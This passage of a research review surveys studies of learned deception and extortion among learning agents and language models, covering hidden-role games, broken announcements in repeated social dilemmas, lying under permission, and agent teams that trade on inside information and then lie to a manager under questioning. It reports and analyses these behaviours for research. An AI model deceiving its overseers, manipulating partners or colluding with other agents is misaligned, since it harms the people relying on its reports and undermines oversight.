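Two extortioners with fixed strategies earn nothing against each other, but if both can learn, each has an incentive to cooperate. In the donation game above, an agent facing an extortioner with χ = 2 can raise its payoff from 0 to 0.6 by cooperating fully. Weis and colleagues observed that each extortioner drew the other towards cooperation within a match, and that training then reinforced the change.

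The two failed versions of the experiment support this explanation. An agent that knows its opponent's strategy does not need to infer it from the opponent's moves, and an agent that never meets varied opponents has little reason to learn to adapt. In both cases, its partner has less to gain from trying to shape its behavior. The second comparison is weaker evidence for the PPI agents, because when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, they also changed those agents' initial training data.

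When two A2C extortioners trained together, they moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The agents may also have lost their ability to respond to defection, since they no longer met the random strategies that had taught them to adapt. Mixing the fixed strategies back in during this stage would test the second explanation.

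Early in the mixed training, the agents drew each other towards cooperation but mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not reciprocate. If they continued to do this, an unconditional cooperator would have remained a target. Weis and colleagues suggest that their findings apply to large language models, which also learn in context from varied experience, but they tested only small networks in a single game.

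### When extortion disciplines and when it harms

The effect of extortion on a population depends on how its members would otherwise behave. With b = 2, c = 1 and χ = 2, an extortioner and a partner that always cooperates get a total of 1.8 per round, compared with 0 for two defectors and 2 for two cooperators. Extortion is therefore much better than mutual defection, even for the victim, and lowers the total only slightly if it replaces mutual cooperation. The total stays above 1.5 however large χ is, as long as the partner always cooperates.

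The best reply to an extortioner is unconditional cooperation, so its victims learn to stop retaliating. If they behave the same way towards others, any defector that arrives later can exploit them for 2 points per round, which may harm a cooperative population more than the extortion itself. Agents like those of Weis and colleagues are less vulnerable because they respond differently to different opponents.

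Extortion also does harm when partners refuse it. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against computer programs. Full cooperation was the most profitable reply to both a strongly extortionate program and a strongly generous one. People cooperated in about 31 per cent of the first three rounds against either program. By the last three rounds, cooperation had risen to 85 per cent against the generous program but to only 33 per cent against the extortionate one.

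People may be less inclined to resist extortion by a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, participants played long matches against what they knew was a computer. They eventually cooperated about equally with extortionate and generous programs, and more than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

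### Whether selfish learning survives

Extortion works on partners that pursue only their own payoff. McAvoy and colleagues asked whether evolution would favour such learners. They compared selfish learners, which accept any small change of strategy that raises their own payoff, with learners that pursue two goals. Learners with two goals mainly try to raise the pair's total payoff when both players earn about the same, and to reduce the difference when one earns much more.

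In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, only about 6 per cent of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, but most pairs did when one of the two learners was fair-minded. Starting from mutual defection, the fair-minded learner cooperates occasionally to raise the total payoff, then finds a strategy that makes cooperation profitable for its partner. It uses the same leverage as an extortioner but doesn't take the larger share, because it also values equal payoffs.

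McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules themselves spread according to the payoffs they produced. When they measured payoffs after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won because it exploited the other learner's early cooperation. After about 60 steps, fair-minded learning won, even when only one in a thousand learners started with it. Fair-minded learning had to pursue both a high total payoff and equality. Learners that pursued only the total ended up cooperating with defectors, and those that pursued only equality often ended up with equally low payoffs.

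This shows that selfish learning can be invaded, but the competition included only a few learning rules, none designed to extort. Selfish learning also survived in some games where pairs of selfish learners reached the highest total payoff. A developer that selects agents after short trials could favour selfish learners that would do worse in longer relationships.

### Changing a partner's rewards directly

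An extortioner influences its partner's payoff only through its own moves. Some multi-agent systems also let agents give each other rewards, which the receiving agent learns from as if they came from the game. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reviewed such systems and warned that an agent could use these rewards to teach others behavior that harms them. The review counts an agent as deceptive if it hides its intentions or convinces others that a poor strategy is in their best interest.

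Chelărescu's main example is hypothetical. In Harvest, a game where agents collect apples that regrow at a rate that depends on how many remain nearby, an agent with unlimited rewards to give could use them to get the others to explore less, then take most of the apples itself. The experiments in the review mostly found that rewards between agents improved cooperation, although several of the researchers warned of exploitation.

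Subtracting gifts from the giver's reward would limit the problem. Suppose an apple is worth 1 point. An agent that knows where to find one will leave it only for a gift of more than 1 point, so the giver would lose more than it gained. Chelărescu reports that Lupu and Precup got their best results when they subtracted gifts this way. But an agent that has not yet explored a patch of apples might stay away for a gift of 0.2, because it has not learned what the patch is worth. The giver then makes a net gain of 0.8 for each apple it takes.

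Chelărescu also proposes letting agents reject gifts from givers with a bad reputation. But the agent in this example would have no complaint to report, because every gift raised its reward above anything it had experienced. The manipulation would be exposed only if some agents kept exploring despite the gifts, or if an observer compared what the recipients earn with what they could have earned.

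## Hidden-role games as tests of learned deception

In a hidden-role game, a few players secretly belong to a team that wins by misleading the rest. The others outnumber them but do not know who they are, and must work it out from what each player says and does. In Werewolf, the hidden players kill a villager each night, and every day the survivors discuss who the killers might be and vote to eliminate a suspect. In Avalon, the hidden players try to join missions so they can sabotage them. In Among Us, "impostors" kill "crewmates" who are doing tasks around a map, and when somebody reports a body, the players discuss and vote.

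The experimenter knows every player's role, so false claims about roles are easy to identify. But some roles require deception, since villagers would vote out a werewolf that admitted its role. A high win rate therefore shows that an agent can deceive when its role requires it, not that an honest agent would turn to deception. The two teams also have opposed interests, as poker players do, so a deceiver is not exploiting a partner as it would in a social dilemma.

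### Rescue the General

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces a game in which agents can mislead each other only through their actions. In its main scenario, four blue soldiers know the direction of a general and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier must find and shoot the general. One green player earns points by harvesting trees, regardless of what happens to the general. Only red can see which team the others belong to, so blue soldiers have to cooperate with players who may be enemies. Red and blue each get 10 points for winning and lose 10 if the other wins. If time runs out, red gets 5 points and blue loses 5.

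In four of the eight training runs, red also received a bonus for misleading others about its role. The bonus for an action is −log ρ, where

ρ = (chance that a red player would take the action) / (chance that a player of unknown role would take it).

By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees the action multiplies its belief that the player is red by ρ. Suppose an observer thinks a soldier has a 20 per cent chance of being red, and the soldier then makes a move that red players would make 10 per cent of the time in that situation and players in general 40 per cent of the time. Then ρ is 0.25, so the observer's belief falls to 5 per cent and the bonus is 1.39 before scaling. An action more typical of red than of other players brings a penalty. Agents had to estimate these chances by learning to predict what others would infer from their behaviour.

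Aitchison and colleagues measured how much probability blue players assigned to each player's true role. The average was 0.707 when red had no bonus and 0.617 when it did. They calculate that a blue player who knew only its own role and the size of each team would average 0.659, and conclude that deception left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the lower average (0.617 ± 0.08) includes 0.659, so blue may have learned nothing useful rather than been misled.

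Misleading blue did little to help red win. Red's average score rose from −8.71 without the bonus to −7.21 with it. Under the scoring rules, this means red won at most 6 per cent of games without the bonus and at most 14 per cent with it. Red players without the bonus did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less valuable to red than they had expected or too hard to learn.

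The green player became increasingly deceptive even without a bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red learned to pass as green, which made blue hostile to green players, so green had to hide its role to survive. If they are right, green should have become less deceptive in the runs where red had no bonus. Their explanation implies that one deceiver can give a bystander a reason to deceive.

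### Elo ratings for deception and detection

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 language models play 2,054 games of a text version of Among Us, each with two impostors and five crewmates. The models were given only the rules, without examples or suggestions on how to deceive. Each model received two ratings based on the Elo system used in chess, one for its results as an impostor ("Deception Elo") and one for its results as a crewmate ("Detection Elo").

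All ratings start at 1500. If an impostor has rating R and the crewmates' average is C, the impostor's expected chance of winning is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400)).

After the game, the impostor's rating rises by 32 × (1 − E) if it won and falls by 32 × E if it lost, where E is its expected chance of winning. An impostor rated 1600 against crewmates who average 1500 has an expected chance of 64 per cent, so it gains 11.5 points for a win and loses 20.5 for a defeat.

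On Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's chart, the models' deception ratings range from 1350 to 1650 and their detection ratings from 1400 to 1550. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason through tasks mostly rated higher for deception than for detection, and were no better at detection than older or smaller models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that advances in frontier models favour deception.

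Team size may explain part of this difference. An impostor is one of two on its team, while a crewmate is one of five and has less influence on the result. Detection ratings would therefore vary less than deception ratings even if models differed equally in both skills, and a model equally good at both would get a higher rating for deception. A separate set of 400 games avoids this problem because one model played all the impostors and one played all the crewmates. Llama 3.3 did better as impostors and the smaller Phi-4 did better as crewmates, but the games included only two models.

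Later results from Werewolf do not show the same imbalance. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,472 games between newer models and estimated how much each model contributed in each role. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest overall ratings and did well as both werewolves and villagers.

All such ratings depend on the opponents. *SocialGym* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini won 89 per cent of its games as the werewolves against other models, but only 37 per cent when it also played the villagers. Elo ratings are relative, so they would stay the same if every model improved equally at deceiving and at detecting deception. They cannot show whether deception is becoming more successful over time unless some opponents stay fixed.

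The players could judge each other only by words and actions, but Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect deception from Phi-4's internal activations. A probe trained on other data ranked a deceptive statement above an honest one 98 per cent of the time. However, the label "deceptive" largely coincided with the impostor role, so the probe may partly have detected the role instead of the deception.

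### When deceivers and detectors train together

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model to play both sides of a simplified Among Us, with four crewmates and one impostor. Crewmates that learned mainly from winning and losing remained poor at identifying the impostor, so the researchers also trained them to predict who the impostor was after each message. They then rewarded each crewmate who spoke by the change in the probability assigned to the true impostor, summed across crewmates. If a message raises that probability from 25 to 50 per cent for each of three crewmates, the speaker earns 0.75. Impostors received the negative of this reward, so they learned to send messages that lowered the probability.

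Crewmates trained with both signals won twice as often as those trained without them. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also found that rewarding detection directly improves it. One model's accuracy at identifying hidden teams in Avalon transcripts rose from about 55 to 78 per cent, while rewarding only wins gave unstable results.

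Sarkar and colleagues then trained crewmates and impostors over several iterations, each against earlier versions of the other side. The crewmates' win rate soon settled between 51 and 56 per cent, even against impostors trained specifically to beat them. Detection therefore kept pace with deception but did not eliminate it, although win rates measure detection imperfectly because crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks.

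During this training, impostors learned to talk like crewmates and to accuse another player when accused. Crewmates who had not seen the killing sometimes believed the impostors. Crewmates also made up evidence to persuade others to vote against the true impostor. Their reward depended on what others came to believe about the impostor, not on whether the evidence was true.

Some early crewmates won nearly every game by all staying silent during the discussion and voting out the only player who spoke, which was the impostor. This strategy would not have lasted, because an impostor that knew about it could have stayed silent too. Sarkar and colleagues prevented such conventions by keeping one crewmate's strategy fixed during training.

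### Deception against unfamiliar opponents

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether skills learned against one opponent work against another. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate winning play, then trained it with reinforcement learning on three hidden-role games against a fixed opponent, Gemma-3-27B. The table gives win rates over those three games and three others that Qwen3-4B had not trained on.

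| Team and opponent | Before reinforcement learning | After 180 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, against the training opponent | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, against a new opponent | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden players, against the training opponent | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden players, against a new opponent | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The majority's gains carried over to the new opponent, but the hidden players' gains did not. The model had apparently learned to deceive Gemma specifically. Some of the majority's improvement came from better coordination. In Werewolf, for instance, the share of votes in which all villagers agreed rose from 35 to 64 per cent. This coordination probably depends less on the opponent's habits than a successful lie does.

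Hidden players also changed how they deceived. After reinforcement learning, the share of their speeches that stated something they knew to be false fell from 13 to 8 per cent, while the share that cast suspicion on a player they knew to be innocent rose from 22 to 34 per cent. He et al. point out that the record of the game can refute a false factual claim but not an accusation. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski (2026) similarly found that deception in 1,100 games of Among Us was mainly equivocation, not outright lies, and that it rarely raised win rates.

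When He and colleagues trained one model on both sides through self-play, training collapsed after about 90 updates and the model produced text until it reached the length limit. Their main results therefore show how deception adapts to a detector that does not learn, while Sarkar and colleagues show both sides adapting.

### Later deceivers against earlier detectors

Sarkar and colleagues tested each generation of crewmates and of impostors against opponents trained to beat it. Because these tests pair neighbouring generations, a stable win rate could mean either that both sides had stopped changing or that old strategies kept returning as the other side lost the ability to counter them.

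Testing every generation of impostors against every generation of crewmates would distinguish these possibilities. If the latest crewmates still defeat the earliest impostors, crewmates have accumulated detection skills. If the latest crewmates lose, a form of deception that had disappeared could succeed again, much as the predator and prey robots returned to a variant of an earlier strategy. Aitchison and colleagues saved their agents every 10 million interactions, so they could have run this test. They evaluated agents against opponents from all eight runs, but did not separate the results by how long those opponents had trained.

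### Deception without an assigned role

Fixed roles prevent deception from becoming rare. In Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's experiment, every game of Among Us had two impostors among seven players, no matter how badly impostors had done in earlier games. Crewmates always had someone to detect, so these games cannot show whether detection declines when deceivers are scarce, as it may when detection takes effort.

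To study persistence, experimenters would have to let agents choose whether to deceive, and ensure that honesty could also be profitable. They could, for example, let an impostor join the crew and share the reward for completed tasks. Agents would also need to keep learning, or to spread according to their payoffs, over many games, so that the share of deceivers could rise and fall. The experimenters could then remove the deceivers and see whether deception returned. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso list games that separate deception from fixed roles as future work. Repeated games in which agents may keep or break their announcements already separate the two.

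A simpler addition is to test trained agents outside the game, as He and colleagues did with AI-LieDar, a set of dialogues in which an assistant has an incentive to conceal unfavourable information. After 240 updates of reinforcement learning in hidden-role games, outright falsification had fallen from 47 to 31 per cent of dialogues, while partial lies, such as concealment and equivocation, had risen from 27 to 45 per cent. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly. Training thus changed how the model deceived in a setting where no rule required it to deceive.

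## Language-model agents in repeated games

A language model that plays a repeated game without an assigned role can choose to stay honest, and in some games honesty does at least as well as deception. If nobody trains the model or rewrites its instructions between rounds, its behaviour can change only because its prompt contains more of the game's history. Persistence and re-emergence then describe how the same agents behave over time, not the share of deceivers in a population.

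Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five that played ten rounds. In each round, the agents planned privately, made a public announcement and then acted. Afterwards they saw what everyone had announced, done and earned, and rated how far they trusted each other. Each agent's next planning prompt repeated its own ratings and comments. The experiment had 126 conditions with 20 groups each. Groups had five copies of one model in 18 conditions and a mix of models in the other 108. The prompts told agents to maximise their own outcome, so the results do not show how often these models would break their word without that goal.

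### The same model in six games

The table gives the share of broken announcements in groups of a single model. Each percentage summarises 1,000 decisions.

| Game | Payoffs | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | All five split the bill, whatever they ordered | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol bar | Going earns 10 if at most two go, otherwise −5; staying home earns 0 | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
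| Tragedy of the commons | Each keeps a catch of 0 to 5 fish, but all get 0 if the total exceeds 15 | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteers get 0 and others 1, but all get −5 if nobody volunteers | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public goods | Tokens kept, plus an equal share of a pool multiplied by 1.5 | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link | Three times the group's lowest effort, minus twice one's own | 15.3% | 0% | 25.0% |

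Claude kept every announcement in the weakest-link game, where an agent gains nothing by breaking one. If the other four agents choose the maximum effort of 5, an agent earns 5 by matching them and only 4 by choosing 4. Claude broke 61.9 per cent of its announcements in the volunteer's dilemma, where each agent does best if somebody else volunteers. Incentives do not fully explain the broken announcements, however, because GPT and Llama also broke them in the weakest-link game and earned less than half of what Claude did.

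Agents that often break their announcements are not necessarily exploiting others. In the diner's dilemma, the Llama agents that announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one averaged 2.99 points, almost the 3 points each agent gets when all cooperate. In the bar game, Llama agents mostly announced that they would go and then stayed at home. This harmed nobody, but two of the five could have gone and earned 10 points each.

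### Changes over ten rounds

Shi and colleagues distinguish four patterns over time: stable deception, fast learning of honesty, a slow decline in deception, and an increase in deception. The table shows examples of each, including two of fast learning.

| Model and game | Broken announcements in rounds 1, 2, 5 and 10 | Average payoff in rounds 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, diner's dilemma | 90%, 97%, 100%, 92% | 2.00, 2.00 |
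| Claude Opus 4.6, public goods | 100%, 17%, 6%, 8% | 5.00, 6.07 |
| GPT-5.2, public goods | 97%, 62%, 11%, 5% | 5.12, 5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, tragedy of the commons | 95%, 76%, 48%, 41% | 0.00, 1.34 |
| GPT-5.2, volunteer's dilemma | 10%, 19%, 36%, 33% | −0.12, −1.53 |

Claude and GPT agents both became honest in the public goods game, but only Claude agents became more cooperative. The average payoff in this game is 5 plus half the average contribution, which implies that Claude agents went from contributing nothing to contributing about 2.1 of their 5 tokens. GPT agents contributed about 1 token on average in the second round, but by the tenth they contributed almost nothing and announced this openly. Llama agents kept breaking between 83 and 91 per cent of their announcements while their contributions fell from about 2 tokens to 0.4, which left less cooperation to exploit.

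Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT agents learned to exploit volunteers. Some probably did benefit from them, but the groups did worse over time. The possible payoffs imply that at most 3 of the 20 groups had no volunteer in the first round, compared with 7 or 8 in the last. GPT agents had seldom planned to break their announcements in this game, so most of those that did had probably changed their minds after hearing the others. An agent can withdraw its offer to volunteer after hearing another agent's, but if all of them withdraw, everyone loses 5 points.

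Broken announcements returned most clearly among Llama agents in the same game. In the first round they broke 98 per cent of their announcements, and nobody volunteered in any group. The rate fell to 41 per cent in the second round, then climbed back to about 70 per cent in the last three. Average payoffs rose from −5 to about 0.2 and stayed there, which suggests that most groups now had at least one volunteer. The agents had apparently learned to avoid the disaster without learning to keep their word. Shi and colleagues call GPT's rise in this game the only increase over time, which leaves out the rise in Llama's rate after the second round.

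### Groups that mix models

Llama's cooperation in the diner's dilemma depended on playing with other Llama agents. The table gives average payoffs when a single agent of one model played with four agents of another and announced first.

| Single agent | Other four agents | Single agent's payoff | Others' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
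| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Shi and colleagues report that these gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten rounds. When one Claude agent joined a group of Llama agents, it earned twice the 2.99 ± 0.01 that Llama agents earned among themselves, and its presence lowered the payoff of each of the four Llama agents by about 1 point.

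Everyone in a group pays the same share of the bill, and the expensive dish is worth 5 points more, so an agent who orders it earns 5 points more than one who orders the cheap dish. Llama earned 1.55 points less than the GPT agents, which means it ordered the expensive dish 31 percentage points less often. Together with the average payoffs, this implies that the GPT agents practically always ordered it and Llama did so in about 69 per cent of rounds. Among Claude agents, who also practically always ordered it, Llama did so in about 48 per cent. Each time Llama ordered the cheap dish, it gave up 5 points of enjoyment and saved 1.2 points on its share of the bill, a net loss of 3.8 points.

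According to Shi and colleagues, Llama behaved as if announcements were commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as cheap talk, meaning statements that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. The GPT results fit this explanation. GPT agents announced falsely 79 per cent of the time, and when Llama announced last, after hearing all four GPT agents, it ordered the expensive dish less often and earned only 0.23.

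The explanation fits Claude less well. Claude agents made false announcements only 14 per cent of the time in these groups, so they usually told Llama that they would order the expensive dish. Llama still lost more to them than to the GPT agents. Judging from the published figures, Llama announced the expensive dish about 80 per cent of the time but ordered it only 48 per cent. It may have continued a habit that worked among Llama agents. If so, a readiness to respond to its partners' orders would have protected Llama, but having more honest partners would not.

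One model can earn more than another without exploiting it. In the bar game, a single Claude agent among four Llama agents earned up to 8.55 points per round, while the Llama agents got almost nothing. But the Llama agents would have stayed at home anyway, so they lost nothing through Claude's visits. Shi and colleagues describe the payoff gaps in this game as minimal, which their full results contradict. In the fishing game, a Claude agent caught about 3.6 fish per round while the Llama agents beside it caught 2.1 each, as many as they caught when playing only with each other.

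In groups with two agents of the minority model, two Llama agents seemed to earn 2.85 points more than three GPT agents in the diner's dilemma. This reversal may come from a labelling error. In the bar game, Llama majorities broke 98 or 99 per cent of their announcements in groups with one agent of another model. For groups with two such agents, the published rates are 43 and 52 per cent for the Llama majority and 93 and 97 per cent for the minority, which could mean that the columns were swapped.

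Claude and GPT agents, by contrast, treated each other equally badly. In the mixed groups that Shi and colleagues describe, about 90 per cent of announcements were false in the first round and none were by the fourth. Trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. Every agent still defected by ordering the expensive dish and earned 2 points, so the higher ratings reflected trust in each other's announcements of defection.

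### Lying with and without permission

Agents in these games never received explicit permission to lie. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of giving that permission in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* Twenty agents, all running GPT-5 mini, managed industry, green energy and military forces for up to 40 turns. An agent could attack a neighbour to seize its industry. The agents shared a biosphere, and all of them lost if it ran out. The prompts falsely stated that green energy could restore it. In most versions of the game, agents also announced whom, if anyone, they would attack next turn.

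The share of declarations that did not match the agent's next action was 44 per cent without permission to lie and 65 per cent with it. Most of the increase came from "diversion", in which an agent names one target and attacks another. Diversion doubled from 17 to 34 per cent of declarations, while "bluffing", or threatening an attack that never comes, rose less.

Bhandary and colleagues conclude that permission to lie amplified an existing tendency to deceive. But they count every mismatch between declaration and action as a lie, including changes of plan, such as when an agent declares an attack but holds back because its target has armed itself. They did not compare declarations with private plans, so the 44 per cent is an upper limit on deliberate lying. The increase of 21 percentage points is better evidence of intent, because permission to lie should not by itself make agents change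 their plans more often. However, agents with permission also attacked somewhat more, which may have created more occasions to change plans.

"Backstabbing", in which an agent declared peace and then attacked, accounted for between 0.4 and 2 per cent of all declarations. This low rate does not establish that declarations of peace were reliable, because the total also includes declarations that did not promise peace. If only one declaration in twenty promised peace, a rate of 2 per cent would mean that agents broke 40 per cent of those promises.

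Despite the lies, groups that could make declarations survived more often. The biosphere ran out in 7 per cent of their runs, compared with 40 per cent when nobody could declare anything. But the average agent did worse, with only 35 per cent surviving, compared with 65 per cent without declarations. The number of attacks rose slightly, and more agents lost everything to their neighbours.

### Deception by one agent and by a team

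Agents working as a team can also cooperate to deceive someone outside it. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of three in a simulated investment firm. The agents received a public recommendation to hold a stock and inside information about a coming merger. They decided whether to trade, reported their reasons to a manager, and answered the manager's direct question about what they had known. No prompt told them to use the inside information or to hide it. In each team, one agent gathered information, another proposed a strategy, and the third made the decision and wrote the report.

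Onyame and colleagues call deception "persistent" if the agent keeps up its false account when the manager asks. This is persistence within one conversation. The agents did not play repeated rounds, so the experiment cannot show whether they would deceive again after being caught.

| Measure | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a trade on inside information | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Deceptive reports, among those runs | 90.8% | 91.4% |
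| Deception kept up under questioning, among deceptive reports | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Persistent deception, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The last row is the product of the three above it. If teams had traded as often as they did but lied at the single agents' rates, persistent deception would have reached 59.8 per cent. About 92 per cent of the increase therefore came from more illicit trading. After an illicit trade, single agents were almost as likely as teams to lie.

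The averages cover seven open models, four kinds of instructions and five pressure conditions, with 100 runs for each combination. The difference between teams and single agents was largest under what Onyame and colleagues call existential pressure, where 87 per cent of team runs and 36 per cent of single-agent runs ended in persistent deception. Under that pressure, instructions to behave ethically reduced deception far more in single agents than in teams, and the gap between them reached 71 percentage points.

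Onyame and colleagues attribute the increase to coordination, but the team prompts also divided the task differently. One agent's job was to pass on relevant public and private signals, which may have made the inside information look like a legitimate basis for a trade. Testing a single agent that works through the same three roles in turn would separate the effect of the roles from the effect of other agents' messages.

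Onyame and colleagues first trained the models on general examples of honesty unrelated to trading, and persistent deception in teams fell from 62 to 30 per cent. They then had a smaller, honesty-trained model guide each model's training on its own responses, which lowered the rate to 15 per cent. The second step did not help in one test of teams facing a high risk of detection, where persistent deception was 12 per cent before it and 14 per cent after.

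### Repetition, reputation and sanctions

Repeated play gives an agent a reason to cooperate only if its partners respond to what it does. Shi and colleagues cite research by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 switched permanently to defection after a single bad interaction with its partner. This behavior, which resembles the "grim" strategy in game theory, deters exploitation but also turns one mistake into lasting conflict. Shi and colleagues also cite CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues that compares mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among language models. In CoopEval, the cooperation produced by repetition deteriorated when co-players varied.

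Jung and colleagues compared small models trained mainly to follow instructions, such as Llama 3.1 8B, with models trained to reason at length, such as Qwen3 8B. In one test, the models played 30 rounds against strategies that either extorted them or treated them generously. Instruction-following models were often reluctant to retaliate, which the study called "passive compliance". Reasoning models tended to focus on the next payoff, which weakened long-run cooperation. A short reminder to maximise the total over all rounds made several of them more willing to reciprocate, so part of their defection came from how they interpreted the task rather than an inability to play conditionally.

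Full cooperation is the best reply to a fixed extortioner, so passive compliance is not necessarily a mistake in this test. But a model that always complies becomes vulnerable when it also cooperates with ordinary defectors.

Reputation can help an agent deal with strangers. Bhandary and colleagues tested this by showing agents how often each neighbour's past declarations had matched its actions. The overall rate of lying hardly changed, although backstabbing became even rarer, but the group did better. Among agents without permission to lie, the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 40 to 54 per cent, and the share of agents that survived from 26 to 32 per cent. Agents with permission showed similar gains.

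Reputation may therefore have helped agents discount unreliable declarations rather than made the declarations more reliable. Bhandary and colleagues did not measure what agents believed, so this is a conjecture. They also report that extinctions fell from 13 per cent of runs without reputations to none with them. These percentages are consistent with 4 extinctions in 30 runs and none in 30, a difference that could be due to chance.

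The effect of a reputation also depends on what other agents can do with it. Agents in this game could attack a liar but could not replace it with a more honest neighbour. Shi and colleagues' trust ratings had even less effect on payoffs in the diner's dilemma, because an agent that distrusted the others still had to share the bill with them. By contrast, cooperators in Anastassacos and colleagues' simulated society could interact mostly with each other.

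There is less evidence on formal sanctions among language models. Bhandary and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues on games with a shared resource, in which agents could punish each other and learn from social feedback. Cooperative norms emerged although the agents did not know the exact payoffs. In Bhandary and colleagues' own game, attacks may sometimes have punished liars, but attackers also gained industry, so the number of attacks does not measure punishment.

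### Cooperation that ignores incentives

Some language models keep cooperating even when defection would earn them more and nobody could retaliate. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* shows this with a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. They keep what they have left if the pool reaches 120, and otherwise lose it all with probability p. If they split the target equally, each player contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so contributing makes the group better off only when p is above one half.

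Four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, although the pool then protected nothing. The table gives average contributions in three situations where an agent would have earned the most by contributing nothing.

| Model | No risk, standard prompt | No risk, told that only its own payoff matters | Beside five partners who always contribute 4 |
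|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 32.9 |

The partners in the last column were scripts that filled the pool by themselves after six rounds. A purely selfish agent that knew this would have contributed nothing, but every model contributed something. Some of the early contributions may have been reasonable, since the models did not know how their partners would behave. Contributions after the pool was full are harder to justify. Grok contributed about 16 units then and Qwen about 8, while the other three models stopped or nearly stopped.

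Several language models could also identify the more profitable strategy when asked, and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount. Their cooperation did not come from a calculation that it would be profitable, or depend on punishment, reputation or a partner's reciprocity, which sustain cooperation in most of the models of learning agents and experiments with them.

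Stating a selfish goal ended most of the contributions at zero risk. This may partly explain why Shi and colleagues' agents, whose prompts told them to maximise their outcome, behaved differently. But at a risk of 10 per cent, where contributing was still unprofitable on average, Claude and Gemini gave their usual 20 units even with the selfish goal. A player that strongly dislikes risk might do the same, so only the contributions at zero risk and those made after the pool was full clearly conflict with self-interest.

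The type of model probably matters too. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* used versions of Qwen and Grok without extended reasoning, and cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models free-ride more in public goods games. Jung and colleagues similarly observed that small reasoning models focus on short-term gains. Better reasoning may help an agent notice when it can profit from others' contributions and when its own contribution is pointless.

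Agents that contribute habitually, as the Grok agents did, are easy to exploit. As the number of Grok agents in a group rose from one to five, most other models contributed less. Alongside five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units, about half of an equal share. Within any group, agents that contribute less keep more, whether or not the group reaches its target.

Habits can also harm a group without benefiting anyone. Qwen agents usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. When the pool needed one more equal contribution from every agent, Qwen withheld its share in 92 per cent of cases and Gemini in 0.1 per cent. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but Gemini groups that included one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. A Qwen agent in such a group that withholds its last 2 units has 22 left instead of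 20, but when the risk of losing them is 90 per cent, it can expect to keep only 2.2.

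## Language-model populations under selection and self-revision

A user whose agent earns too little can replace it, copy a more successful user's setup, or let the agent rewrite its own instructions. Each can make exploitation more or less common in the population, even if the underlying language models stay the same.

### Ten generations of a donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment on such changes. Twelve agents running the same model each wrote a strategy, then played 12 rounds of a donation game, starting with 10 units each. Each round, a donor could give some of its units to a recipient, who received twice that amount. Agents alternated between the two roles, and donors saw how the recipient had behaved earlier. No two agents met more than once, so cooperation depended on indirect reciprocity. After each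 game, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each experiment ran for ten generations.

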